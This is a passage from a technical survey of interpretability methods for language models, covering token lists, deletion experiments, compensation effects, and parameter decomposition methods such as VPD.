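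Selecting latents by writing direction could also produce the result by itself, since a latent that points toward a token's embedding might be expected to affect that token's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the single-token latents with the other latents that pointed in the most similar directions. The difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. But in one early layer of Llama, the average fall was 1.91 for the single-token latents and 1.32 for these controls, which were not closely matched. Much of the effect in that layer may come from direction alone.

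In later layers, the selection may also include latents that fire on a token other than the target. One latent in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has the target token "al", but its published label is "the word et". It probably fires on "et" and promotes "al", as in "et al.", in which case the measurement does concern the real next token. This could help explain why the logit falls more in late layers. With GemmaScope, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the model's layers and 0.262 in the last. Deletions in early layers disturbed the following layers more.

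The autoencoder families also differ in recovery, which Cho and colleagues define as the share of latents whose token, after the deletion, stays within twice its previous rank among the model's predictions. They read the rank at the same layer with the logit lens, so recovery measures whether the rest of the residual stream still carries the word, not whether later layers repair the damage. Recovery was 62 to 71 percent for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models and 96 to 98 percent for LlamaScope. Other latents in LlamaScope therefore seem to hold much the same information as the deleted one.

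Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the autoencoders were trained. But it could instead come from the language models, because they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and tested no other autoencoder family on either. GemmaScope's own recovery rises to 91 percent on Gemma-3-1B. When they compared two autoencoder families on the same Gemma models and words, recovery was nearly equal, at 65.6 and 67.5 percent, although deletions in one family disturbed later layers more. A latent's importance can still depend on the autoencoder. A second autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B also has a latent for "al", and deleting it lowers the logit by 2.72, compared with 0.38 for the GemmaScope latent.

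### How well the token predicts the expert

An expert fires when the router sends it a token. In both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the router picks an eighth of the experts at each position. An expert that fires at that average rate can't have a lift above 8 for any token, so its token list will never look as clean as a rare latent's.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, measured how much the token reveals about the choice of expert. Their simplest predictor counts which experts each token went to in one set of text and predicts the same ones in new text. A second predictor uses the previous token as well. A third uses the sparse autoencoder latents active at that position, which can carry information from anywhere earlier in the passage. For gpt-oss-20b, the F1 scores, averaged over experts, were:

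| Predictor | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Token and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Active latents | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

Predicting every expert at every position would score about 0.22. In layer 12, the token alone scores only slightly above this baseline and the previous token adds little, so most of what the router uses there must come from further back or from a more abstract property of the text. The latents do badly in layer 16, where the autoencoder is also least accurate. OLMoE is more predictable. In its layer 11, the token alone scores 0.564 and the latents score 0.740.

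Tests that put the same word in different contexts give similar results. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) ran "apple" through gpt-oss-20b in everyday text and in text about code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, and later layers shared fewer. An earlier study of another model, OpenMoE, had found that experts specialize regardless of context, which *The Myth* attributes to insufficient training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared "bank" in phrases about a muddy river and a central bank. At the first routing step, the two phrases shared only 14.3 percent of the experts used in either. This figure comes from one word in one unusual model with over 8,000 experts, so it illustrates the effect of context but can't be used to estimate its typical size.

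Lasy and colleagues base a method on this kind of contrast. They take a latent that helps predict an expert and collect passages where the latent fires, one set where the router chose the expert and one where it didn't. A language model then describes how the two sets differ. They do this for up to 45 latents per expert, and instruct the model to give specific descriptions, such as "an opening bracket straight after a function name in Python" rather than "an opening bracket".

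The resulting descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, in a test where answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. A list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.30. Descriptions written from token pairs and from whole passages each scored 0.42. Those from token pairs were narrow and missed more of the expert's firings (recall 0.59), while those from passages were broad and predicted too many (precision 0.30).

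### One task or many

The two expert studies disagree about what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert does a fairly specific task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and most of their labels score above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert handles unrelated things. For example, one expert's description covers both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. They also sorted latents into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 latents that best predicted an expert fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with one group if they all shared a subject and about 17 if they were assigned at random.

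The scores are not comparable. Herbst and colleagues take their positive examples from the 40 passages in which the expert adds most to the residual stream, and half of their test passages are positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sample from everything the router sends to the expert. When they ran Herbst and colleagues' labelling method on their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. An expert could perform one recognisable task where it contributes most and still receive many other kinds of tokens. The second test is fairer for judging when an expert fires, and its results favour the view that experts have many uses.

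### When a token list is enough

A token list adequately describes when a component fires if a few tokens make up most of its firings and it fires on most of their occurrences. The "after" component in GPT-2's first layer, from *ICA Lens*, probably meets both conditions because its firing doesn't depend on other context. Even then, the list doesn't show what effect the component has when it fires.

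If the firing share is high but the occurrence share is low, the token is necessary but not sufficient for the component to fire. The researcher should then compare passages where the component fires on the token with passages where the token occurs but the component doesn't fire. The second set can't come from the top examples, because those only show where the component fires.

The invented legal component has the opposite problem. It fires on 80 percent of occurrences of "plaintiff", yet that word accounts for under 5 percent of its firings. If all 104 of its firings on "the" are inside contracts and court rulings, then it is tracking legal passages, and "the" is as much a part of its behaviour as "plaintiff". Someone reading the list by lift would miss this and call it a detector of legal vocabulary, because the lift for "the" is only 1.04. The lift is that low because the component fires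 on "the" at a high rate in legal passages but not at all elsewhere, which averages out to about its rate across all tokens.

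## Evidence from deletion: which next-token predictions get worse

The hypothetical legal component fires on "the" throughout contracts and court rulings, but a list of the tokens it fires on can't show whether it helps the model predict legal text. Deleting the component can show this, though the result also depends on what the researcher replaces it with and how the rest of the model responds.

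### The same push at different levels of confidence

The deletion effect is how much deleting a component lowers ln p(y), where y is the token that actually follows. It equals the rise in the model's loss at that position, and it is negative if the model predicts y better without the component.

The size of the effect depends on how confident the model already was. Suppose deletion lowers the logit of y by δ and leaves every other logit alone. If the intact probability was p, the softmax formula gives

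deletion effect = δ + ln(1 − p + p × exp(−δ))

For an unlikely token the second term is close to zero, so the effect is close to δ. As p approaches 1, the effect shrinks toward zero. With δ = 2:

| Probability, intact | Probability, deleted | Fall in probability | Deletion effect (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.009 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
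| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The component raises the next token's logit by the same amount in all three rows. Ranking positions by the increase in loss, in nats, puts the first row on top, even though the model gives that token a low probability with or without the component. Ranking by the fall in probability puts the second row on top. The third row is not at the top of either ranking, so a component that mainly helps with near-certain predictions will look unimportant.

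One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which fall by exactly δ in every row. Deleting the invented bracket neuron from the first section raised the loss by 0.69 nats in the sentence about the enzyme and by only 0.11 in the line of code, which suggested that the neuron mattered mostly in prose. But the log-odds fall by 1.00 in the prose and 0.75 in the code, so the neuron's effect in code is about three-quarters as strong. The loss rises less there mainly because the model already gave the closing bracket a probability of 90 percent. The change in nats is still the right measure of how much a component helps the model, since training minimizes the loss, but it is a poor guide to what the component does.

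The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution moves:

KL = sum over every token v of p(v) intact × ln( p(v) intact / p(v) deleted )

The KL divergence from the intact model's predictions to those made after deletion is the average deletion effect over all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It includes changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not occur in the text, which the deletion effect can miss. But it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the component was helping or hurting the prediction.

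### From single positions to a list of predictions

A deletion run over a million positions produces a million effects. Grouping them by the token that actually follows, and averaging within each group, turns them into a readable list. Here is part of such a list for another invented component, which fires after numbers in business news:

| Next token | Positions | Mean deletion effect (nats) | Mean change in the token's own logit |
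|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | 300 | 0.40 | −0.9 |
| million | 700 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
| percent | 500 | −0.20 | +0.6 |

Deleting the component lowers the logit of "dollars" and raises the logit of "percent", so the component promotes "dollars" and suppresses "percent". After the deletion, the model predicts "percent" better where it is the right answer. It predicts "million" worse, even though that token's logit doesn't change, because "percent" is a plausible alternative at those positions and gains some of the probability. A researcher who looked only at the change in loss, measured in nats, would list "million" as a second token that the component promotes.

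The last column gives each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Oskin points out that deleting components shrinks the residual stream, so the model's final normalization step divides by a smaller number and all the logits shift together. In GPT-2, raw logits gave a negative ratio between the actual and the expected damage from a deletion. He therefore uses the margin, which is the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. A common shift changes neither the margin nor log-probabilities. But dividing by a smaller number also widens the gaps between logits, so neither measure completely removes the effect of this change in normalization.

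A large effect on one token also means little if the deletion affects the other tokens as much. Oskin divides the fall in the target's logit by the average absolute change in the other logits. In a 12-layer model he trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture, this ratio was 5.1 when he deleted the 16 components that contributed most to the target, but 3.0 when he deleted the 16 with the largest activations. Activation size is therefore a poor basis for choosing components to delete if the aim is to change one prediction and leave the rest alone.

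### What goes in the component's place

A model has no setting for "absent", so a deletion always substitutes some other value. Researchers use four kinds:

- Zero removes the whole contribution, including any constant part that later layers have come to rely on.
- The mean, taken over a sample of text, keeps the constant part and removes only the variation.
- A resampled value comes from the same component on a different text. Each one is realistic, but a single draw is noisy, so the researcher has to average over many.
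- An optimal value is the constant that leaves the model with the lowest average loss. By definition it does no more average damage than zero or the mean, so it gives a cautious estimate of how much the model needs the component to vary with its input.

If a component rarely fires, its mean activation is close to zero, so replacing its activation with zero or with the mean has nearly the same effect. If the bracket neuron's average activation is 5 when it fires, and it fires at 0.62 percent of positions, its mean over all text is about 0.03. The choice matters more for an attention head, which adds something at every position. A head that always adds roughly the same vector could look essential when its output is replaced with zero and useless when it is replaced with the mean. Both results would be correct, because zero removes the vector, while the mean keeps it and removes only its variation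 between positions.

Oskin deleted the components that contribute most to a prediction by replacing their values with zero, the mean or a resampled value. The share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods, because a large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reached the same conclusions with the mean as with zero. These results don't guarantee that the methods will agree for a component with a small effect, because the replacement value can affect the prediction as much as losing the component does.

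### One position or all of them, one route or all of them

The bracket neuron fires at the opening bracket and affects the prediction of the closing one. A researcher who deletes it only at the position just before the closing bracket will find no effect, because the neuron is inactive there. Deleting it at every position shows the effect but not which firing caused it. To find that out, the researcher has to delete one firing at a time and measure the effect at every later position. This takes a separate run of the model for each firing, so it is practical only for a sample of firings.

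A component can influence a prediction directly or through later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the output when every other component is held at its original value, and the total effect as the change when later components recompute from the altered residual stream. An ordinary deletion measures the total effect. The direct effect can be computed without a second run, because the logit lens, with the normalization fixed, gives the component's direct contribution to each logit. Only components at the position where the prediction is made have a direct effect, since the output of components at earlier positions has to pass through an attention head to reach it.

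Oskin checked how well direct contributions predict the effect of deletion. Deleting components that supplied under 5 percent of the push toward a token lowered that token's score by about a third of a logit, and deleting those that supplied over 15 percent lowered it by more than two logits. The correlation was 0.60. Direct contributions also overstate the importance of late layers. The later half of his model contributed about twice as much directly as the earlier half, but deleting the top 16 components in the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the top 16 in the earlier half.

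### A head that suppresses repeated words

The best-known component characterized by its effects on ordinary text is attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) replaced the head's output with its mean over a large collection of web pages and looked for the positions where the loss rose most. The top 5 percent of positions accounted for half of the head's total benefit.

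In most of these passages, the head makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues called this copy suppression and tested for it with three conditions: a token already in the text is among the ten most likely predictions when the head receives its input, that token is one of the two the head attends to most, and it is one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. In a sample from the top 5 percent, 80 percent of positions met all three.

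The other two records would have been less useful here. The head acts on "and" in this sentence, but almost any token can come just before a mistaken repetition, so counting the tokens it fires on would have shown little. Most of the head's effect on the loss is also direct, which made the deletion record unusually easy to interpret.

McDougall and colleagues then checked the mechanism in the head's weights. They used a simplified setting where the head attends to a single token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. On real text, the equivalent figure was 78.2 percent of the cases where attention was strong. The head's attention also matches its proposed role, since for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the head attends most to the token the model is about to predict.

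The final test reversed the deletion. They removed everything the head does *except* copy suppression, keeping only the tokens that the model was most strongly predicting and only the part of the output that lowers those tokens' logits. They then compared the resulting damage with that of deleting the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept / average KL with the head deleted)

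The explanation accounted for 76.9 percent of the effect of deleting the head, and for 88.1 percent at the 1 percent of positions where deletion changed the predictions most. Nearly a quarter of the overall effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

Over ordinary text this head lowers the loss, because most of the repetitions it suppresses are mistakes. Earlier work on the name task with John and Mary had made it look harmful, since in that task it lowers the logit of the right name and deleting it improves the answer. The 2023 study by McDougall and colleagues explains only this one head in a small model. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker versions in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

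### When other parts compensate

Deleting a component that matters can cause little damage if later parts of the model compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. They compared every later layer's direct effect on the answer's logit before and after the replacement.

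The total damage from deleting a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect. If later layers had relied on the deleted one, the total should have been at least as large. For attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For example, if a component directly contributes 2 logits to a token with a probability of 0.60, deleting it without compensation would raise the loss by 1.27 nats. With 70 percent restored, the logit falls by only 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.28 nats.

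McGrath and colleagues found two sources of this recovery. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. In one example, layer 20 partly compensated after they deleted attention layer 18. The other source was the late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading token and lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. This model was trained without dropout, the technique of randomly disabling parts of a model during training, so the existing theory that models learn to compensate because of dropout can't be the whole explanation.

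The experiment deleted whole attention layers and feed-forward blocks on one kind of prompt, so the 70 percent figure does not apply to single neurons. But smaller deletions show the same effect. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

Copy suppression is one mechanism behind this. In the name task, three heads copy the right name to the output. Deleting them leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, so those heads lower the name's logit less and the answer partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the recovery to the two suppressing heads. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend to the name more once the original heads have stopped copying it. The suppressing heads also compensate for each other. If head 7 stops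 lowering a token's logit, a similar head in the next layer receives a stronger prediction of that token and lowers its logit instead.

A small deletion effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because other components may compensate for its absence. A researcher can check for this by comparing the total effect of the deletion with the component's direct effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. Researchers can also delete two components together. If deleting either A or B alone raises the loss by 0.05 nats but deleting both raises it by 1.3, each can compensate when the other is missing. Oskin's model has 46,080 components and so over a billion pairs, too many to test in practice. A researcher can narrow the search by deleting A and looking for later components whose contributions change.

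### When parts cancel

Contributions to a logit can be positive or negative, and most of them cancel out. In Oskin's model, the combined push against the predicted token was 20 times the net push toward it at the median, and seven times across the 18 models he examined. A large contribution may therefore have little effect on the result. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that first-layer components received a lot of credit for the answer on every prompt they tried, with or without the name task. On matched prompts that removed the task, components already known to perform it appeared much less often among the main contributors, while first-layer components hardly changed. The researchers compare the first-layer contribution to a constant offset. Comparing matched prompts is an easy way to separate such an offset from a response to the text.

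Cancellation can also make a deletion effect far too large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, first asked whether the latents whose deletion does the most damage are also the ones that appear most reliably across training runs. They trained several autoencoders on the same language model from different random starting points, deleted each latent in turn and ranked the latents by the average rise in loss. They counted a latent as shared if another autoencoder had a latent with a similar writing direction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

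The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at certain positions. Because of them, a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point mostly elsewhere if their unwanted parts cancel. If training limits only the number of active latents, both solutions are equally good, and each run produces a different set of latents.

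Delisle and Tan give a simple version with two latents. Each writing direction is at an angle θ to the dominant direction, on opposite sides of it, so that their sum lies exactly along it. If they rebuild a signal of size a, the squared errors after deletion are:

| Latents deleted | Total squared error | Part outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| one | a² / (4 cos²θ) | (a² tan²θ) / 4 |
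| both | a² | 0 |

At θ = 80°, deleting one latent gives an error of 8.3a², while deleting both gives a². The error is larger when only one is deleted because nothing cancels the unwanted part of the remaining latent.

To test whether this happens in real models, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each of the top 50 latents into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it, and deleted each part separately. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting whole latents one at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.50 nats. Deleting only the outside parts raised it by 5.07 nats, and deleting only the parts along the dominant direction raised it by 0.28. When they deleted all 50 at once, the loss rose by 5.65 nats for the whole contributions, 4.43 for the parts along the dominant direction and 1.98 for the outside parts. Deleting a single latent therefore does damage mostly by breaking a cancellation,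 and removing the massive activation itself matters mainly when all the latents are deleted together. Random sets of 50 latents showed no such cancellation.

The replacement value affects how many top-ranked latents are shared across runs. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by replacing activations with zero, only 5.5 percent of the top 50 were shared, and replacing them with the mean gave 4.0 percent. Replacing each positive activation with another positive value from the same latent raised this to 83 percent. That method never switches a latent off, so it measures whether the model needs the exact strength of the activation. With the same method, only 27.5 percent were shared in Pythia-1.4B, so changing the replacement value does not reliably make the rankings agree across runs.

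A better approach is to leave the dominant direction out of the autoencoder's training and add it back afterwards. In every model where the top latents had been less reproducible than average, this raised the portion of the top 50 shared between training runs to between 73 and 99.5 percent. For an existing autoencoder, a researcher can exclude latents that point even slightly along the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this removed 2.3 percent of the latents and lowered the mean effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. Most of the damage in the original ranking therefore came from latents that another training run would not have found.

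The problem does not affect every autoencoder. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, 87 and 92 percent of the top latents were already shared. Training that penalizes the size of the activations, not just their number, also avoided the problem in all eight models where Delisle and Tan tried it. The experiments cover learned latents, not neurons or heads. A latent that tops a list of deletion effects is still suspect until the researcher has checked its direction.

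### Effects that arrive later

The bracket neuron's effect appears several tokens after it fires, and the way models learn makes such delays likely. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask why a model trained only to predict the next token should compute anything that doesn't help with that token. They separate the training signal for a property at a given position into three parts. The first, the direct part, comes from predicting the next token there. The second, which they call pre-caching, comes from later positions, whose attention heads read the earlier one. The third arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a property that helps at one position is computed at others too.

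One of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks isolates pre-caching. The model receives a run of random tokens, followed by tokens drawn from those that most often came after "A" in that run. During the random run, knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next one, but the model needs that information later. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, their two-layer models could not learn the task.

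They also trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello and looked at squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. The influence from later positions on the model's record of those squares was clearly positive (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 3.05), while the direct influence could have been zero (−4.69 to 2.74). Shared parameters also contributed to these squares.

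These experiments track training signals, so they give a reason to expect delayed effects but don't measure how large those effects would be in a deletion experiment. They also suggest that some firings have no effect on the next prediction or any later one. For example, the bracket neuron may fire on square brackets only because the weights that detect round brackets also respond to square ones.

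Oskin looked for later effects on a larger scale. At one position he kept the few dozen components that contribute most to the prediction and deleted all the others, then did the same with an equally large random set. Keeping the main contributors raised the loss far less at the position itself. Over the next 512 tokens the loss rose by about the same amount in both conditions, and he concludes that the deleted components were not mainly storing information for later. The comparison alone can't establish this, because both conditions delete over 99 percent of the components at the position and would lose any information spread among them. The small absolute increase in loss is better evidence. Over the next 16 tokens it was only 0.090 and 0.071 in the two conditions. But these figures are averages over ordinary positions, and they could easily stay small even if the effect on one closing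 bracket were large.

### Random components are an easy comparison

Deleting anything from a model is likely to do some harm, so a deletion effect needs a baseline. The usual control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also matches component type, so the control for four heads and two feed-forward blocks is four other heads and two other blocks. This matters because a feed-forward block is much larger than a head. For most of the six tasks studied, deleting the task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than deleting the matched control.

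The result was different under a harder control, in which the study also deleted the circuits of other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, this was almost as damaging as deleting the task's own circuit, which caused an average drop only 0.7 percentage points larger. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same feed-forward blocks, which seem necessary for everything the model does. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, though few of the same neurons appeared in the circuits for different examples of a task.

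For a single component, the equivalent control is another component of the same kind, in the same layer, that fires about as often and has a similar average effect. If deleting either one worsens predictions of the same tokens, those predictions are probably just sensitive to disturbance. Deleting a randomly chosen component would not show this, because most components do almost nothing at any given position.

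### Carrying a prediction, losing it and rebuilding it

The number of components responsible for a prediction can mean three things, and Oskin measured each on his 12-layer model. He counted each neuron and each attention-head channel as a component, 46,080 in all, and used predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

| What the components do | Median number |
|---|---|
| Carry 90 percent of the net push toward the token | 53 |
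| Change the prediction if deleted together | 13 |
| Reproduce the prediction with all others at that position set to zero | 8 |

The first number, 53, was found without deleting anything. It is how many direct contributions, added from the largest down, are needed to reach 90 percent of the net total. The count depends heavily on which total is used. It rises to 11,974 if the target is 90 percent of the positive contributions alone, and to 23,971 if absolute values are used. For example, if 60 components each contribute +1 and 50 each contribute −1, the net is 10, so any nine of the positive components add up to 90 percent of it, even though the other 51 each contribute just as much. Oskin argues that the opposing contributions mostly maintain the residual stream and that the net is what the model writes as its answer. That interpretation is reasonable, but the count of 53 depends on it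 and so can't be used to confirm it.

For the second number, Oskin deleted components in the same order until a different token became the most likely. Deleting the same number of components at random changed the prediction at most 5 percent of the time. For some predictions, no number of deletions from the list changed the most likely token, and the median excludes those predictions.

The third number comes from a search that adds the components a set is missing and then removes any it can do without. Oskin excluded the 12 percent of predictions on which the model produced the right token with no components kept. On the 115 remaining predictions where the search succeeded, eight random components never reproduced the token. The eight largest contributors did so only 7 percent of the time, because they need other components to activate them. The model processed the rest of the text normally,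 so attention channels in the set could still draw on full information from earlier positions. The search uses the known answer at every step and may miss smaller sets, so eight is an upper limit on the number of components needed at one position.

The search can also find more than one set of components that is enough to produce the right token. When Oskin started the search from random components, it succeeded about as often and ended with sets of the same size, but a fifth of these sets shared no component with the set from the original search. For those predictions, deleting any component in one set leaves the other intact. A component can therefore belong to a sufficient set and still have a deletion effect near zero.

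## Components trained so that most can be deleted

Parameter decomposition uses deletion to find components, whereas researchers delete neurons, heads and latents only after finding them. It splits a model's weight matrices into pieces and trains the pieces so that, at any given position, most of them can be deleted, in any combination, with little effect on the output. Passing a deletion test therefore provides new evidence for a decomposition only if the test is harder than the ones used in training.

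### From attribution to adversarial deletion

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. They looked for components that add up to the model's weights, while using as few as possible for any one input. Each component was a complete set of weights, so it took up as much memory as the model. The small four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues has about 28 million weights in its layers, so 10,000 such components would contain 280 billion numbers.

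Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in June 2025, eased this problem by using rank-one subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. In the small model, a subcomponent has at most 3,840 numbers. SPD also trained a network to predict which subcomponents the model needs at each position, and tested those predictions by deleting the other subcomponents by random amounts. This test was enough for toy models with known mechanisms but too easy for language models. An optimizer could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose deletion made the language model's predictions worse than random guessing.

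Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) trains against such combinations. It also penalizes frequent use, because nothing in SPD discouraged a single subcomponent from serving two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues published VPD online in May 2026 and as a preprint in October.

### Masks and causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each v is a reading direction and each u is a writing direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition may require. The remainder Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture. VPD treats it as unneeded everywhere and penalizes its size.

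A separate eight-layer transformer assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, at each position. This network reads the activations for the whole passage, so a causal importance, unlike an activation, can depend on text after the firing token. This makes sense when the model needs a subcomponent at an opening bracket only because a closing one comes later. The right half of a printed window may therefore help explain why a subcomponent fires.

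The importance sets a lower limit on the mask m, the number by which VPD multiplies the subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

A subcomponent's mask can take any value from its importance up to 1, so an importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, and an importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1. Training runs the model with the masked weights, measures the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, and adjusts both the subcomponents and their importances to keep that divergence small.

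There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so VPD chooses them in two ways. For random masks, it draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimizer adjusts the values of r step by step to maximize the KL divergence.

### One position with three subcomponents

The numbers in this example are invented. After "The treaty (signed in 1951", a model assigns the closing bracket a probability of 0.60. Three subcomponents of one weight matrix affect that token's logit. A adds 3, B adds 2 and C subtracts 2, and B and C write along the same direction with opposite signs. Suppose A has an importance of 1 and B and C each have an importance of 0, which seems reasonable because deleting B and C together changes nothing.

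| Masks | A | B | C | Combined logit | Probability of ")" | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only A kept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One random draw | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial, if B and C had importance 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Keeping only A reproduces the prediction exactly, and the random draw comes close. The optimizer changes the prediction most by deleting B and keeping C. Training can raise the importances of B and C, which limits how much of them the optimizer can delete but increases the penalties. It can also replace the pair with one subcomponent whose reading direction is the difference between theirs. That subcomponent has an activation of zero here, so masking it can't change the prediction. Cancelling groups like those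 that Delisle and Tan found among autoencoder latents therefore raise VPD's training loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of why deleting all the unneeded components at once is too weak a test. For every text in the training data, a researcher could make up a component that reproduces the model's output on that text, and give it an importance of 1 on that text and 0 on all others. Keeping only the important component would reconstruct the output perfectly, but the components would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. Switching on a few of the supposedly unneeded components would ruin the output.

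### The two penalties

Without an importance penalty, training could set every g to 1 and pass every deletion test. The penalty sums g^p over all subcomponents and averages the total over positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

This still gives no reason to split a subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes. If the model needs it at 1,000 positions in a batch, 500 for each purpose, the importance penalty is 1,000 whether or not training splits it. The frequency penalty therefore uses the total s of a subcomponent's g^p over the batch:

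frequency penalty = s × log₂(1 + s)

This is about 9,970 for one subcomponent used at 1,000 positions and about 8,970 in total for two used at 500 each, so splitting reduces it. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a rounding error in a subcomponent's weights does damage wherever the model uses that subcomponent, so a description of the model has to give the weights of frequently used ones to more digits. They don't claim that this is the best measure of simplicity.

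### Two senses of active

A subcomponent's local activation depends only on the input x to its weight matrix:

activation = length of u × (v · x)

Causal importance concerns the final output instead. The two can differ for understandable reasons, as one subcomponent in the small model's second layer shows.

An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with one at each earlier position, called the key. The better they match, the more the head attends to that earlier position. The subcomponent belongs to the matrix that produces the queries, and its activation is high on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "appeared". Its causal importance is usually high only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "there was a risk", both activation and importance are high, whereas in "he was excited" the subcomponent has a high activation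 but little or no importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced the difference to the keys. Two key subcomponents match this query strongly. One is active on "it", and the other responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words has appeared, no key matches the query, and the query has little effect on attention. The detector is crude, because a verb can match an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

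The reverse case, high importance without activation, should not occur. A subcomponent with zero activation adds nothing, so deleting it changes nothing. If the importance network gives it a high score, the score is wrong. But a weak activation can be important if later layers amplify it.

Passages chosen by activation suggest that this subcomponent detects linking verbs, while passages chosen by importance suggest that it detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems". The researchers explained the difference by comparing passages where both measures were high with passages where only activation was high.

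### How much of the model survives

The decomposition of the small model has room for 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 are alive, meaning their average causal importance exceeds one millionth. On average, 205 are in use at each position, with 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with several kinds of mask, leaving out the remainder Δ each time. They also give the share of the original training computation at which the model had reached the same loss:

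| Masks | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 kept | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 kept | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 kept | 3.02 | 8.0% |

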